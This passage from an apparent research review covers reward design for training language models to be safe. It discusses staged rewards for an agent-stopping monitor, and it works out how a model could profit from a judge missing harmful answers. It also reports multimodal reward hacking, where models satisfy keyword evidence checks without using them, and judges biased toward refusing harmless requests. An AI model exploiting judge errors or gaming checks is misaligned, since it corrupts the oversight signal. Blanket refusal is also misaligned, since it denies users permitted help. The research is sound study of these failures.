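None of these designs tests grades of safety alone. *StepSafe* (2026) comes closer, with a monitor that can query or stop an AI agent during a task. The binary reward gave equal credit for querying and stopping, while the staged reward favoured stopping once the agent had reached the point of a violation. The monitor stopped 71.7% of unsafe runs with the staged reward, compared with 62.9% with the binary reward, but its overall score barely changed (41.2, compared with 41.0). The staged reward taught the monitor which safe action to take more than it improved overall performance.

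Lee and colleagues' probability reward also did not clearly improve d′ over the binary reward. They recommend adding a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts, but list refusals of borderline prompts as an unsolved problem.

Adding other rewards to a basic check for harm can still improve safety. When Sun and colleagues removed their rewards one at a time, safety fell most without the reward for harmless content, substantially without the reward for safety reasoning, and only slightly without the reward for consistency between reasoning and answer.

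### More to exploit

Rewarding helpfulness makes a judge's mistakes more damaging. Under a binary safety reward, a harmful answer that the judge misses earns the same as a refusal. Under the product reward, it can earn more than any safe response, because a full answer is also the most helpful. Using the scores in the earlier table, suppose the judge gives a full harmful answer an s of 1 when it misses the harm and 0 when it catches it. Such answers would earn more on average than a bare refusal if the judge missed over 10% of them, and more than a partial safe answer if it missed over 70%. Teaching the model to write partial answers before reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did, therefore also provides some protection against judge errors that the model could exploit.

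Extra checks can also introduce new errors. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their first reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added keyword checks for visual evidence. The table gives the share of responses that a much larger model classified as reward hacking.

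| Reward | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer check | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and evidence checks | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The answer check helped at every size, mainly by reducing the reward for blanket refusal. The evidence check slightly worsened results at every size, because a model could satisfy it by naming objects without using them in its reasoning. When a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the more reliable judge, but that experiment also changed the task, to questions about charts.

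A detailed reward can also keep the old bias towards refusal. In an example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge compared four responses to a harmless request, two at a time. The best answer, which used the files available to the model, earned 2.5 points. A refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two generic answers, even though the judge's instructions favoured helpfulness in borderline cases.
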